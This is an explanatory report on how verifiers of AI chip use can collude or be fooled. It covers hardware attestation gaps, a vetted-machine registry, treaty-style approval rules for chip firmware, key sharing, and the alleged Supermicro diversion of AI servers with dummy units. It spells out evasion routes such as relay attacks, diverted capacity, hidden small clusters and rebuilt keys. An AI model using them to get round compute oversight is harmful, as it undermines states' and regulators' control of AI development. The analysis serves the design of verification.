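# Collusion among verifiers that attest to AI compute use and hardware state

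## What compute verifiers attest to and how a quorum works

Verifying AI compute means checking claims about the specialised chips that train and run AI models: where the chips are, what software runs on them and how much work they have done. The prover is the party whose chips are in question. A verifier checks such a claim and signs a statement about it. An attestation is a signed statement that a machine is in a given state, is in a given place or did a given computation. Either the chip or a verifier that has examined it can sign an attestation.

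A false attestation can let a forbidden training run pass as a permitted one, so some proposals require a quorum, meaning that a set number of verifiers in a group must agree before a statement counts. A quorum protects well against one member who errs or lies alone, but much less well against collusion, in which members knowingly agree to certify something they have a duty to refuse. Commercial products already use hardware attestation, while quorums for AI compute exist mostly as designs.

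### Who wants AI compute verified

In November 2026, the United States extended its export restrictions on advanced AI chips to chips that customers use remotely. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if a data centre anywhere in the world will give companies based in China and certain other countries more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100s, a data-centre chip that the field uses as a unit of measure. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, reports that the rule was introduced because Chinese companies have been renting capacity in Southeast Asia that they could not otherwise obtain. Renting a chip remotely does not move it, so shipping papers cannot show who is using it.

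Nvidia has announced that it will require some overseas cloud providers to run Fleet Intelligence, a tool that checks which chips they hold and where, for audits by the US Commerce Department. The tool is already in use, and Nvidia says it covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*. Nvidia both supplies the tool and sells the chips it checks.

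Limits on training runs would require far more. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international control of AI, four of which set numerical limits. The lowest threshold for a ban is 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of a computation) per training run, and the highest is 10^27. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, argue that states may refuse to restrain themselves if they cannot trust others to do the same. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that under a treaty each state might both prove its own compliance and verify that of its rivals.

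Customers have a narrower interest. A hospital that sends patient records to an AI service wants to know that the operator cannot read them. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), by the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, describes cloud customers who expect continuous remote proof that the machines handling their work are genuine and behave correctly. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) names Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil as companies whose private AI services already rely on such proof, and asks whether treaty inspectors could reuse it.

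### A hardware attestation, step by step

The proof comes from a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor that isolates a program from everything else on the machine, including the software of the company that operates it, and signs a report of what is running inside. In AMD's version, SEV-SNP, the protected program is a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares physical hardware with others. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes the procedure, which can be summarized in four steps.

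1. **Measurement.** As the virtual machine starts, a small security processor on the AMD chip computes a fingerprint of its initial contents. It takes one page of memory at a time and folds each result into the next, along with the page's address and permissions. One changed byte, or the same pages in a different order, gives a different final value.
2. **Key.** During manufacture AMD fuses secrets into each chip that no software is supposed to be able to read. The chip derives its signing key from these secrets and from the version numbers of its firmware, so no two chips share a key and a firmware update changes it.
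3. **Report.** The security processor puts the measurement, the firmware versions and normally the chip's identity into a report of about one kilobyte, adds 64 bytes that the program supplies, and signs the whole. A verifier can send a random number beforehand and look for it in those 64 bytes, which rules out the replay of an old report.
4. **Check.** The verifier fetches the chip's certificate from AMD, traces it through an intermediate key to AMD's root key, and makes sure that AMD has not revoked it. A valid signature proves only that genuine AMD hardware produced the report. The verifier still has to compare the measurement with the expected one, which someone must have computed in advance from software that others can rebuild byte for byte.

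Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), which do most AI computation, follow the same pattern. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of these GPUs, traces the check from an identity key fused into the GPU, through a chain of five certificates, to 64 measurement records that the verifier compares with Nvidia's reference values. An AI job usually uses both kinds of processor. On systems with Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a remote party checks the two reports together, and the GPU releases its session keys only after the chain passes validation.

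### What the report leaves out

A valid report identifies a program, but it is not evidence that the program behaves well or that nobody has broken into it since launch. Asad and colleagues list both among the things attestation does not prove.

For compute verification, the more serious omission is that attestation reports don't show who has physical control of the machine. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) notes that reports from AMD and Intel processors certify that the chip is genuine and what software is on it, but not where the machine is or who can open its case. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) makes the same point about Nvidia's reports. Chipmakers don't promise protection against active physical tampering, which researchers have carried out with equipment costing under $1,000. AMD's designers assume that whoever houses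 the machine will not attack it. Customers of a large cloud company can tolerate this assumption because the company has a reputation to lose. In compute verification, however, the prover often owns the building, so the assumption means trusting the party being checked.

Location checks can narrow the gap. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one method, in which a server at a known place sends a signal to the chip and the chip replies with its attested identity. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. The check depends on the honesty of whoever runs the server, and a chip in an approved country may still be controlled by an unauthorized party. Rezabek and colleagues instead propose a second signature, from a security module that the data-centre owner vouches for,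 and have built a prototype on Google Cloud. They assume that the owner has no stake in the result, which a state could hardly accept when checking a rival's own data centres.

Even a truthful report covers only the virtual machine that requested it. Gloria Z describes an operator who starts a second virtual machine that runs a different model without monitoring. Neither machine can detect the other. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10^15 operations a second, and its operator diverts 1% of the capacity. The diverted share would perform 10^24 operations in about 100 days, even though every report the verifiers received was genuine.

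All of this depends on the chip maker's keys. Anyone who controls them can in principle produce valid reports for any software, without having a chip.

### From one verifier to K-of-n

To fill these gaps, someone has to judge whether the code is acceptable, whether the building is secure and whether the maker's keys are safe. If a single verifier makes these judgements, one mistake, bribe or government order decides the result. Asad and colleagues write that AMD's design "trades trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one". Gloria Z thinks relying only on hardware vendors from one country would probably be unacceptable in a treaty, and suggests adding more keys to spread the trust. Trusted Computing Group says collusion is less likely when the chipmaker and cloud operator are separate, but notes that cloud companies increasingly make their own chips. For enforcement, Baker and colleagues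 suggest requiring several parties to approve any action.

A K-of-n quorum turns this idea into a rule. There are n members, and a statement counts once K of them have agreed. Take five verifiers, each with a signing key. Each receives the chip's report, makes its own checks, and signs or declines. A regulator, treaty body or customer who relies on the result counts the valid signatures and accepts the statement when there are K. (Some designs have the members hold pieces of one shared key instead.)

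In a K-of-n quorum, any K members can certify a false claim, because counting signatures does not distinguish honest ones from dishonest ones. In a 3-of-5 quorum, for example, a coalition (the members who collude) of three can do so even if the other two refuse to sign. Blocking a decision takes n−K+1 members, since their refusal leaves only K−1 to sign. In a 3-of-5 quorum that is also three. A 4-of-5 rule makes false certification harder, because it takes four members, but makes blocking easier, because it takes only two.

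The number of members needed to certify and the number needed to block always add up to n+1. With n fixed, each increase in K therefore reduces liveness, the ability of a quorum to reach a decision when members are absent or refuse. To raise both numbers at once, a designer has to add members. For example, a 4-of-7 quorum takes four members to certify and four to block.

Whether false signatures or withheld signatures are the greater danger depends on what the quorum signs. If K of the n members must agree before a prover gets a clean certificate, K colluding members can issue a false one. If K must agree before anyone declares a violation, n−K+1 members can shield the prover by withholding their signatures.

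Honest error is the problem that quorums handle best. Suppose that each of five verifiers has a 5% chance of approving a given false claim by mistake, and that one verifier's mistake makes another's no more likely. The chance that three or more fail together is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116,

or about 0.12%, once in some 860 false claims. A lone verifier would pass one in twenty. The table below applies the same method to other rules, and also gives the chance that the quorum stalls if each member is independently absent 5% of the time.

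| Rule | Members needed to certify falsely | Members needed to block | False claim passes through independent error | Quorum stalls through independent absence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 1 | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4-of-5 | 4 | 2 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5-of-5 | 5 | 1 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

The 0.12% depends entirely on independence. It is legitimate to multiply 0.05 by itself only if the first verifier's failure carries no information about the second's. Colluding members fail together because they have agreed to, so their three signatures reflect one decision, and the individual error rate has no bearing on how often they make it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that on 1% of false claims three members of a 3-of-5 quorum have an agreement to sign. The chance that a false claim passes is then about 1.1%, nearly ten times the figure for honest error alone.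 More careful checking by each verifier would barely reduce it. (A flaw in equipment that all five use also breaks independence, without anyone's intent.)

### Hardware that nobody has shown the quorum

A quorum can attest only to hardware that someone has shown it, so neither a high K nor perfect honesty helps with chips its members do not know about. Baker and colleagues therefore split verification into two tasks: checking that declared uses of compute follow the rules, and checking that there are no undeclared uses. Signed attestations help mainly with the first.

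Better algorithms tend to reduce the compute needed for a violation, and Koopmanschap and Barten examined how this affects enforcement. They distinguish between keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding chips that are already hidden. They judge that the first two stay feasible for longer, because inspectors can watch each known chip and very few companies can make the advanced components. The search for hidden chips becomes intractable first. If that search fails, they write, the regime "monitors only the compute that actors choose to show".

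Koopmanschap and Barten argue that satellites can usually pick out a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, because it draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks odd on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 is harder to identify because its cooling units resemble those on hospitals and supermarkets. The research institute Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that records would still leave on the order of a million unaccounted for after further tracing. They also cannot rule out that an owner who actively conceals a site could hide 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal.

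The 10,000 figure is uncertain because it comes from a single open study of satellite images, which acknowledges that more effort, or an intelligence agency, might find smaller sites. However, an installation of 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container with no distinctive cooling outside. The 1% in Gloria Z's example is the same number of chips. Running at the same speed, the container would pass 10^24 operations, the lowest threshold among the proposed bans, in just under four months, without any verifier having to sign anything false.

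## Three kinds of quorum and what collusion yields in each

The five verifiers in the 3-of-5 example report a fact by signing a statement about a chip. Other groups use the same counting rule to authorise a change, such as a new limit on what a chip may run. Still others use it to jointly hold a secret, such as a cryptographic key that nobody can use unless K members contribute.

A coalition's gain from colluding depends on the kind of quorum. In a reporting quorum, it gets a false record. In an authorising quorum, it gets a rule that machines obey even though the members had a duty to refuse it. In a quorum that holds a key, it gets a working copy, which it can use from then on without asking anyone.

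The three kinds of quorum are also at different stages of development. A small registry of cloud hardware already operates, and companies offer software that splits keys, but neither is used to enforce limits on AI training. Quorums that authorise rules for AI chips are still at the design stage.

### False records: the Proof of Cloud registry

Proof of Cloud, an alliance mostly of blockchain companies, tries to supply the machine locations that attestation reports leave out by publishing a list of machines its members have vetted. iExec's *Proof of Cloud* names eleven members, including iExec, Phala Network, Secret Network, Oasis and Flashbots. The code repository for the alliance's website lists only Phala and Secret Network.

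Machines are added to the list through what the alliance calls a ceremony. zkVerify (2025), an alliance member that checks cryptographic proofs, describes the first one, held at the Devconnect conference for five machines at the hosting companies OVH and Leaseweb. Participants ran prepared scripts, sent the machines random challenges, checked the Intel attestations as they arrived and compared hashes of the results. zkVerify says the alliance's methods include facility visits, but it lists none among the steps of this ceremony. After the ceremony, the registry links each processor's unique identifier to a facility. Members can add entries but not change old ones.

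A customer who later wants to check a machine sends the machine's attestation to a server that runs the alliance's software. Proof of Cloud's *Confidential VM Quote Processing Server*, the documentation for that software, describes the procedure. The server verifies the attestation, extracts the hardware identifier, and checks it against lists of revoked and approved machines. If the machine passes, the server issues a signed token containing the identifier, the time and the measurements of the software. The token is not an endorsement of the software.

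The number of members who must agree, K, is less clear. iExec writes that a group of members must all sign off on a machine, and zkVerify writes that several members sign each entry and none can approve one alone. Neither gives a value for K, and both descriptions would fit a K of two. If K were two among eleven members, two colluding members could enter a false record, and blocking a record would take ten. The repository describes verification as multi-level and includes a draft charter numbered 0.1, so the levels and the signing rule may well change.

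By default, one server signs tokens alone. Proof of Cloud documents a multi-signature mode that an operator can switch on, in which each server returns only part of a signature. A quicker query, which checks whether a machine is on the list, bypasses this mode. A customer may therefore depend on one member's honesty even if several members signed the registry entry. Proof of Cloud's companion tool, *verifiers*, checks Intel attestations through Phala's interface, so an error or a lie by Phala could affect every Intel result the tool returns.

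Suppose K members register a machine that is actually in the prover's garage. The prover may be able to open the case, extract the chip's signing key and forge reports for any software, and every server will find the machine's identifier on the approved list. One joint lie thus supports any number of false attestations until someone revokes the entry, whereas a quorum that signs each claim separately would have to lie each time. The members also have a stake in which machines are trusted. Phala, for example, runs a confidential computing cloud and gains when customers trust such machines.

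Using the registry for AI compute would extend its current use. The server's documentation covers attestations from Intel and AMD processors but gives no format for Nvidia's GPUs.

### Data Center Execution Assurance

A registry entry records where a machine was when members vetted it. Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), the prototype that Rezabek and colleagues built on Google Cloud, produces fresh evidence each time a verifier requests it. It combines the chipmaker's report with one from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip in the server that records which software the machine started. The data-centre owner certifies the TPM's identity.

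DCEA comes in two versions. In the more demanding one, a tenant rents a whole physical server and installs its own software on it, so the verifier can trust neither the operating system nor anything else the tenant controls. The procedure has four steps:

1. As the server starts, an Intel security feature measures the firmware, the operating system's core and the program that will serve as a virtual TPM. It stores the results in the physical TPM.
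2. The physical TPM locks the virtual TPM's signing key to those results. If someone starts the server with different software, the key stays locked.
3. The protected virtual machine puts a hash of the matching public key into its own attestation report, which Intel's hardware signs.
4. The verifier sends a random number and receives both reports. It checks Intel's certificates and the owner's, confirms that the hash matches the key, and compares the start-up measurements that appear in both reports.

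The main threat is a relay. A tenant could run the protected virtual machine on hardware at home, where the tenant can open the case, and forward every TPM request to an honest server in the cloud. Both reports would be genuine but come from different machines. The hash in the third step exposes the mismatch. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) adds that limits on response time make a long detour detectable.

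In the simpler version, the cloud company runs the host software and the virtual TPM itself. Rezabek and colleagues acknowledge that the proof then depends on the company's operational integrity as well as on hardware sealing. Their prototype uses Intel processors because AMD's do not yet keep comparable measurements of software that loads after launch.

DCEA looks like a 2-of-2 quorum, since a verifier needs signatures from both the chipmaker and the owner. But only the owner can attest to location, because Intel does not know where its processors end up. The owner can defeat the scheme without Intel's help, either by certifying a TPM outside its own data centre or by opening the case and extracting the keys. Only the assumption that the owner has no stake in the result rules this out. In any quorum, an additional signer makes collusion harder only if it can check the same claim as the others.

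Intel has a leaner scheme called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which the cloud provider signs a token that lists a machine's identity as part of its inventory, and the hardware includes that identity in every report. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach point out that a colluding data-centre operator could take an endorsed machine out of the building, and it would keep producing valid proofs until the token expired or the provider updated its inventory. Every signature would have been accurate when the provider made it. The Proof of Cloud registry seems open to the same problem, since a moved machine's entry stays valid until someone adds the machine to the revocation list.

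### Illegitimate rules: flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are proposed additions to AI chips that would check or enforce rules about the chips' use. *Part II* of a series commissioned by the British research agency ARIA (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes two components. A guarantee processor monitors the chip and can restrict what it does, and a secure enclosure protects the processor and the chip from tampering. The target was deployment by 2027, but Petrie and Aarne estimated that chips with flexHEGs built in by the chipmaker would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of work to displace older chips in frontier development.

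Because AI technology changes quickly, the rules on the chip must be able to change too. Petrie and Aarne require that a device accept new rules if and only if enough parties named in advance have authorised them. In *Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) work out how this could operate under an international agreement.

The parties, called approvers, would be major states or groups of states. Their public keys go into the guarantee processor during assembly. To change the rules, the approvers sign a firmware update, and the device installs it if it carries enough valid signatures. Each update expires after a set time, for example three months, which a clock on the device tracks. The device then locks down unless its owner has installed a newer update or enough approvers have signed an extension of the current one. Aarne and Petrie generally assume that a device would also block reinstalling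 earlier versions.

The expiry date allows a coalition to impose a rule on a state that rejects it. Suppose five states have one signature each, new rules need four signatures, and extensions of existing rules need three. Four states sign an update that slows down the kind of chip the fifth relies on. The fifth can decline to install it, but its current rules expire within three months, and it has only one of the three signatures it needs to extend them. When the rules expire, its chips lock down. The state can't avoid this by opening the chips, because the version of the enclosure meant for enforcement would permanently disable a chip if someone tampered with it.

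Aarne and Petrie give a similar example, in which a coalition with a controlling share of votes throttles a type of chip or AI model that mainly one state uses. They suggest the motive could be political disagreement or a wish to make a leading AI developer share its technology. The coalition might also be able to make its control permanent. Petrie and Aarne allow for updates that change the rules for accepting later ones, so in principle the four states could sign an update that removes the fifth state's key, leaving it no vote on later rules.

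#### Consensus, supermajorities and vetoes

Aarne and Petrie focus on a consensus rule, which gives every approver a veto because all of them must sign new rules. Four out of five approvers therefore cannot impose a rule by colluding. However, the most risk-tolerant approver determines how strict the rules can be, and agreement takes longer as the number of approvers grows. Consensus also protects only the approvers, who could all sign a rule that harms everyone else. This is one reason to let smaller states act as a collective approver, as Aarne and Petrie suggest.

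The main alternative is a vote in which k of n votes suffice and some states may have more votes than others. A state is then safe from the rest only if it has enough votes to block them, which takes n−k+1 votes, or four out of ten if the threshold is seven. Aarne and Petrie give the figure as n−k, which is one vote too few. They expect major states to negotiate for a blocking share, which would give each of them a veto in practice. But without such vetoes, a supermajority could restrain a state that was accumulating too much power, and states that don't know whether they will be the target might accept the risk.

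Vetoes become dangerous when combined with expiry dates. If new rules and extensions both need every signature, one approver can shut down all the chips by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie worry particularly about an approver that has secretly found a way around the mechanism on its own chips, because it could disable everyone else's chips and keep its own running. Requiring fewer signatures for an extension removes this threat but creates another. The table shows the trade-off for five approvers who must all agree on new rules.

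| Signatures needed for an extension | Approvers who can keep old rules in force | Approvers who can shut the chips down by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

The middle column matters when all five states have agreed on stricter rules. If one signature is enough, a state can publicly sign the new update and secretly extend the old one for some of its own data centres. The chips there cannot detect that a newer update exists. In this case the illegitimate rule is too lax, which disadvantages the states that complied.

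Aarne and Petrie discuss two remedies besides requiring more signatures. Chips could attest remotely to the version they run, though a state might move some of its chips to a secret site and claim they were lost in transit. Each approver could also keep its signing key in a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs, so that the approver could not sign two conflicting updates. They leave the details of the second remedy to further research.

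One could also see the veto as desirable, because frontier development would then continue only with the consent of every major stakeholder. Aarne and Petrie think this is most feasible if chips for AI research can be separated from chips that serve finished models. The veto would then cover only the research chips, so a refusal to sign would not take critical services offline.

#### Fallback rules and ratchets

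One of several additions that would limit what a coalition could do is a baseline rule set, which would replace the lockdown. A device whose rules had expired would revert to restrictive default rules that still allowed small-scale computation. In the five-state example, the fifth state would keep its everyday computing but lose the ability to train frontier models. Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major state would accept that indefinitely, and they consider a baseline very hard to implement in early versions.

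The agreement could also restrict the content of later rules, for instance by forbidding any that disadvantage a particular state. Such a principle is difficult to express precisely enough for a device to apply. A ratchet, which lets rules become more permissive but never stricter, is easier to specify. The simplest way to build one is to drop the expiry dates and let owners choose whether to install an update.

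A ratchet would prevent four states from throttling the fifth. The four could still collude to loosen the rules on their own chips, and an honest majority could not tighten them if new evidence of danger appeared. Owners could also decline updates that fix security flaws. Whether a ratchet helps depends on which form of collusion the parties fear more.

### Rebuilt keys: secrets held in shares

A key that signs attestations or unlocks confidential data is a single point of failure if one company holds it. The usual solution is to split the key into shares held by different parties, such as competing cloud providers, so that any K shares reveal the key and fewer reveal nothing about it.

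The standard method hides the key in a curve. For a K-of-n split, someone chooses

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + a₍K−1₎x^(K−1),

where s is the key and the other coefficients are random, and gives member i the value f(i). K points are enough to determine the curve and with it s. In a 2-of-3 split the curve is a straight line. If the key is 7 and the random coefficient is 4, the three members receive 11, 15 and 19. The first two can subtract 11 from 15 to find the slope, 4, and then subtract that from 11 to recover 7. A member who knows only the 11 learns nothing, because a line can run from that point to any possible key. (Real systems use very large numbers and carry out the arithmetic modulo a prime, which keeps a single share from leaking even approximate information.)

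A thief who breaks into one of the three providers gains nothing. To recover the key, two colluding providers need only tell each other their numbers and do the subtraction on a private computer. They send no request to the third provider, and its share doesn't change. An outsider who wants the key has to persuade K holders to give up their shares, at a price that depends on what each holder stands to lose.

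Silence Laboratories documents a product called Trio that holds keys in this way. Two server nodes each store their own share of a key, and customers can deploy Trio on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's form of trusted execution environment. The documentation also includes a setup that runs both nodes on one local machine. Anyone with full control of that machine has both shares, so the number of shares does not reliably show how many independent holders there are.

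Placing each share inside a TEE helps against software intruders and ordinary employees, since the program in the TEE can withhold the share. It helps less against the provider, which can open the machine. DCEA also relies on trusting the building's owner, but here K owners would have to violate that trust together.

Secret-holding quorums for AI compute are mostly proposals. VCC's *Questions · How to participate*, part of a draft scheme for verifying training runs, describes an escrow that would keep detailed evidence encrypted until an agreed trigger, then disclose it to everyone simultaneously. The scheme is not running as a network, and its multi-party verification is still to come. If members of such a scheme held the decryption key in shares, K of them could collude to read their rivals' evidence early, defeating the simultaneous disclosure.

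The three kinds of quorum can overlap. Members who report or authorise can do so with a shared signing key, where each member computes part of a signature and the parts combine into one. Depending on the method, the combined signature may or may not reveal who took part. K colluding members can follow the normal procedure to sign something false, or they can rebuild the key. Anyone with a copy of the rebuilt key can then sign alone, which reduces a 3-of-5 rule to 1-of-1 without the other members' knowledge.

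Recovering from a rebuilt key is also harder than recovering from a false record. An alliance can revoke one registry entry and leave the rest in place. But once a coalition has rebuilt a signing key, everything signed with that key since then is in doubt, and the alliance doesn't know when that was. The alliance also has to replace the key on every device that trusts it. If the key decrypts data, replacing it protects only new material, because the coalition can still read whatever it copied that was encrypted under the old key.

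### Harm, signatures and later checks

The table compares the three when K members collude.

| | Reporting a fact | Authorising a change | Holding a secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the coalition obtains | A false record | An illegitimate rule | A copy of the key |
| Who suffers | Those who rely on the record | Those whom the rule restricts, or those who keep to a stricter one | Those whose data the key protects, or who trust its signatures |
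| Does the act leave a signature? | Yes, on the record | Yes, on the update | No |
| Can anyone check it later against the world? | Often, while the facts last | The effects, but not the legitimacy | Only through later misuse |

A false record describes something outside the quorum, so an inspector can check the record against it. If the registry lists a machine at a Leaseweb facility, someone can go there and look for it. This check works best for facts that persist. An inspector who arrives in June can establish where the machine is, but may be unable to tell where it was in March or what it was computing then.

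An authorised rule leaves no such fact to inspect. A state whose chips slow down can measure the lost speed, and it can examine the update and its signatures, because its devices install only signed updates. But those signatures are valid, and the procedure worked as designed. Whether the four signers broke their obligations depends on what the agreement allowed and on their reasons. A secret extension of old rules is easier to judge, since it contradicts an update that the same state has signed. However, outsiders are unlikely to see it, because only the chips that benefit from it need a copy.

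Honest members also learn of collusion differently in each kind of quorum. When verifiers vote on a claim, those who declined to sign can say so publicly as soon as the false certificate appears. An outvoted approver learns of the new rule when the update reaches its devices. An honest holder of a key share receives no such signal, and the first evidence may be a validly signed attestation for a machine that inspectors cannot find. Even then, the forged attestation would look the same whether K holders had pooled their shares or an outsider had stolen them from K providers.

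## Collusion compared with theft, shared faults, deception and common control

K valid signatures on a false certificate do not prove that K members colluded. A thief may have used their keys, or a defect in hardware they all rely on may have misled them. The members may also have inspected a convincing fake, copied each other's answers or taken orders from the same owner. Each cause needs its own remedy. Raising K makes collusion harder but barely helps against a shared defect, and harsher punishment cannot deter a verifier who does not know anything is wrong.

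### What counts as collusion

Collusion occurs when quorum members knowingly decide together to certify or authorise something they have a duty to refuse, or to misuse a secret they hold jointly. This definition implies four tests, and a case is collusion only if it passes all of them.

1. Did the members themselves sign, or hand over their shares of the secret?
2. Did they know that they had a duty to refuse?
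3. Did each of them act on an understanding with the others?
4. Could each of them have refused?

The table shows which test fails for each of the other causes, and whether the two usual remedies help.

| Cause | Test that fails | Does a higher K help? | Do heavier sanctions on members help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion | None | Yes, the coalition needs more willing members | Possibly, if members expect exposure |
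| Stolen keys | Members acted | Yes, if they store their keys separately | They encourage careful storage |
| Shared hardware flaw | Members knew | Barely | No |
| Deception | Members knew | Only if members gather different evidence | They encourage care but do not stop the deceiver |
| Idle copying | Members had an understanding | Less than it appears to | Yes, if someone can catch idle members |
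| Common control | Members could refuse | Only once K exceeds the owner's seats | Only if they outweigh the owner's gain |

Several causes can combine to produce one false certificate. If a certificate needs K signatures and m members would sign a false statement because they have been fooled or never check, a coalition needs only K−m members who know the statement is false. In a 3-of-5 quorum with one deceived member and one who signs whatever arrives, a single dishonest verifier can supply the third signature. That verifier has lied but has not colluded, since nobody else agreed to anything.

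### Stolen keys

A thief must steal three keys to sign for a 3-of-5 quorum. If each member has a 2% chance of losing its key to the same thief in a given year, and the thefts are independent, the chance that the thief gets at least three keys that year is about 0.008%, or one in 13,000. Under a 4-of-5 rule, the chance of getting enough keys falls to less than one in a million.

These figures assume a stolen key is useful for only a year. If the members never replace their keys, a thief can collect them over several years. After five years, each member's chance of having had a key stolen is 9.6%, and the chance that the thief holds three or more keys is 0.76%, nearly a hundred times the one-year figure. If the members replaced their keys every year, the five-year risk would be about 0.04%. Storing the keys separately matters at least as much. If all five members keep their keys with one cloud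 provider, a single break-in may expose all of them, whatever K is.

Sanctions on quorum members don't deter a thief outside the quorum, although a penalty for careless storage gives members a reason to guard their keys. A severe penalty may encourage members to conceal a theft. A member who has colluded can also claim that someone stole its key, which is hard to disprove from the signature alone.

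### One flaw in everyone's hardware

Two attacks published in 2025, both requiring physical access to a server, show how a single flaw can affect every verifier. *WireTap* (Seto, Duran and colleagues, 2025) extracted an attestation key from a server with SGX, Intel's older form of TEE, which protects a single program. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to newer servers with SGX, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. TDX and SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines.

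With a key from a genuine Intel machine, an attacker can sign a report naming any software, and verifiers who follow the normal procedure will accept it until Intel revokes the key. Chuang and colleagues also used forged reports to undermine Nvidia's confidential computing for GPUs, since an AI job's proof depends on the processor's report as well as the GPU's. A job could then appear to run inside a TEE without having its protection.

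If a prover gives such a report to five verifiers, all five will find it valid. Let c be the chance that a shared flaw makes everyone accept a false claim, and let P be the chance that enough members err independently. The false claim passes with probability

c + (1 − c) × P.

A higher K reduces P but leaves c unchanged. If c is 0.5% and each member has a 5% chance of approving a false claim by mistake, as in the earlier example, a 3-of-5 quorum passes about 0.62% of false claims. A 5-of-5 quorum passes about 0.50%, so the stricter rule removes only about a fifth of the risk.

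Using equipment from different makers helps only where the members choose the equipment. They can run their own software on machines from Intel, AMD and others, but the prover's chip has one maker, and all the members depend on that maker's keys.

The attacks also affect quorums that keep each member's key share in a TEE so that members can't pool the shares. A member who can extract the share from its own server regains the ability to collude. A false statement still requires K members to decide to use the flaw, so the case passes all four tests, and heavier sanctions could still matter.

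### Deceived inspectors: the Supermicro case

A prover who can't break the hardware can try to mislead the people who inspect it. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a California company that builds servers for AI, with conspiring to divert servers with restricted chips to China (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*). The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The account that follows consists of the prosecutors' allegations.

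Liaw and Chang had a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, order servers as if for its own use. It bought about $2.5 billion worth between 2024 and 2025. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them through Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. Between late April and mid-May 2025, servers worth at least $510 million were sent to China this way.

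*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) recounts from the indictment that Supermicro's compliance team became suspicious as the orders grew, put holds on shipments and began audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds, and Chang allegedly helped produce false leases to suggest that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

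Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China*, gives the fullest account of the audits. For the first, in 2024, Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor whom Supermicro itself employed. Before a stricter one in August 2025, Sun and Chang filled Company-1's warehouses with "dummy" servers, non-working replicas in Supermicro boxes. Sun said the job would need about 100 people, along with forklift operators and a shuttle bus. During the audit, Supermicro's compliance worker was away from the site at entertainment that Company-1 had paid for. Sun later told Liaw that the audit had gone smoothly and had covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. (The Justice Department writes of thousands of dummies, Gerut of hundreds.)

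In December 2025 the US Commerce Department sent its own officer. Sun and another broker allegedly prepared some of the same dummies, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers, while surveillance cameras recorded them. Sun then introduced himself to the officer as "Michael" from Company-1's law firm.

The table sorts the checks by cause, on the assumption that the allegations are true.

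| Check | How it allegedly failed | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Review of orders | False records named Company-1 as the final user | Deception |
| Holds on shipments | Liaw and Chang took steps to remove them | An overruled refusal, outside all six categories |
| 2024 audit | Chang arranged a "friendly" auditor | Corruption if the auditor knew, otherwise unclear |
| August 2025 audit | Dummies stood in the warehouses and the compliance worker was elsewhere | Deception, helped by an inducement not to look |
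| December 2025 inspection | The officer saw relabelled dummies and heard false statements | Deception |

None of these failures is clearly collusion among verifiers. An auditor who knowingly passed a fake inventory would have conspired with the party being checked, but the definition also requires an agreement among members of a quorum. In this case, one person or team handled each check, and no second verifier had to sign. A corrupt prover would have needed to corrupt only one verifier at each stage (a 1-of-1 rule), so the case offers little evidence on how hard it is to corrupt three verifiers who must act together.

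The overruled holds raise a different problem. The compliance team allegedly refused to approve the sale, as a quorum needs its honest members to do. But if a manager with an interest in the sale can lift the team's refusal, that refusal is only advice. In a formal quorum, a refusal would leave the certificate without the team's signature, and nobody could add it without the team's key.

#### Would more verifiers have helped?

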